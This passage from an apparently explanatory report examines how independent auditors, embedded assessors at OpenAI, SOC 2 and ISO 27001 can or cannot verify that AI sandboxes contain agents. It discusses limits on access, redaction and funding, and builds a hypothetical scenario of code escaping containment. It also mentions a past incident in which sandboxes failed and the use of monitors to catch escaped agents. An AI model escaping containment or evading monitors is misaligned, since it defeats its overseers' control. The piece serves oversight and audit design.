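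| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run | Only whether monitors would notice misbehaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with no results published on internal-only models | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience | No |

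None of these arrangements focuses on containment. The omission is striking at OpenAI. Two days after the company named the assessors, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed keeping models in sandboxes as its safeguard during research. No outside assessor is assigned to check whether those sandboxes hold, even though the summer's most serious incident began with sandboxes that failed.

Goodfire's and METR's work on monitoring could still help, because a monitor may catch an agent that has escaped. But the hypothetical operator claims that code can't escape, and being able to detect an escape doesn't support that claim.

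Many researchers say OpenAI has fallen short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

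Access to employees and their messages would be especially useful for a containment audit. An auditor who could have searched OpenAI's internal messages might have connected the early warnings that its leaders missed.

Apollo's terms show how restricting conversations could affect such an audit. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, although NPR reports that they can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

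Suppose the invented operator's auditor worked under the same rules as Apollo, and an engineer mentioned over lunch that some jobs had moved to an ordinary server during an outage. If the auditor couldn't find the server and the operator refused to confirm the story, the auditor couldn't publish it. The auditor could still say, as Apollo may about OpenAI, that the operator had refused to confirm something, and explain how this limited the audit's conclusions. That right is valuable, but customers would learn very little about where their code had run from reading that the operator declined to confirm one statement.

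The rule against Transluce publishing results about internal-only models would also be a serious problem for a containment report. Laboratories most need containment for models they haven't released, so the report would omit the most important results. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone other than the staff who manage the project will see them.

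Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Both points seem right. The scopes could also grow, and Apollo Research, one of the assessors, has proposed a format that would suit containment. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. An operator could submit the claim "no code in a sandbox can exchange network traffic with anything except the mirror", and the evaluator would know exactly what to attack.

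### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord.

A company could keep a promise to hire an auditor by commissioning an audit of its paperwork, without letting the auditor test a sandbox. The accord's value for containment will depend largely on whether the audits cover the limits on what agents can reach, and whether auditors test those limits themselves. Without common standards, the companies' contracts may well differ in scope, which would make the reports hard to compare.

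The pledge also leaves open how to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the partners who manage the Anthropic account may still want to keep it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

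### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

Business customers who ask about security often receive a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Both involve an outside examiner, but neither was designed to show that code can't escape from a sandbox.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually of several months. The company writes the description of the system that the firm examines.

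An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an organisation's system for managing information security meets an international standard. The organisation must assess its risks, choose controls and review how well they work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. It covers only a stated scope, which might be one office or one product.

For the invented operator, a Type 2 report could provide evidence about one of the claim's assumptions, that staff don't change the policy. The accounting firm might pick 25 policy changes and confirm that a second engineer approved each one. It probably wouldn't try to break out of the sandbox or look for a bug in the proxy. If the approved policy let the mirror fetch any address on request, the control would still pass because the engineers had followed the procedure.

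An ISO certificate is even less specific. It would suggest that the operator has a process for finding and handling such risks. A customer should check that the stated scope includes the sandbox servers and the mirror, and should ask a SOC 2 holder for the full report, including the exceptions the auditor found. Neither document gives much protection against an operator that hides a server, because both start from the operator's own account of what it runs.

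### How far an audit can respect confidentiality

Operators have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

Attackers can also target auditors, so an operator that lets an auditor copy its server list adds a place from which the list can leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Even so, METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

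Some of these problems have practical solutions. The auditor can read sensitive files on the operator's premises instead of taking copies. A few members of the audit team can see the most sensitive material under a stricter agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The operator can also be given time to repair a flaw before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among OpenAI's principles for assessors. The delay should have a fixed limit, or the operator could postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

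Redaction is harder to deal with. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also explained that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have interpreted it differently, and outsiders have no way to check.

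That report also shows why readers should check each report's terms rather than rely on the auditor's name to judge how free it was to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, although three weeks earlier it had announced only narrow categories for redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies likewise approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

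Containment should need less secrecy than research methods. The hypothetical operator could let its auditor publish the wording of the claim, a hash of the full policy, the software versions, the number of servers sampled, the number and kinds of attacks tried, and every successful escape once it had been repaired. None of this would help a competitor much. The operator could fairly withhold server locations, alarm settings and customers' names.

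If important evidence has to stay private, a second auditor could examine it and say whether they reach the same conclusion. This would guard against the first auditor's mistakes or bias, provided the operator didn't choose both auditors. It would not help if the operator withheld the same records from both.

For the invented claim, a level 2 audit could show that the operator's configurations, logs and sampled servers match the published boundary, if the auditor chose the samples and was free to publish any failures. It would not rule out a server the operator had hidden. A SOC 2 report or a brief embedded assessment of the AI model would leave most of the claim unexamined.
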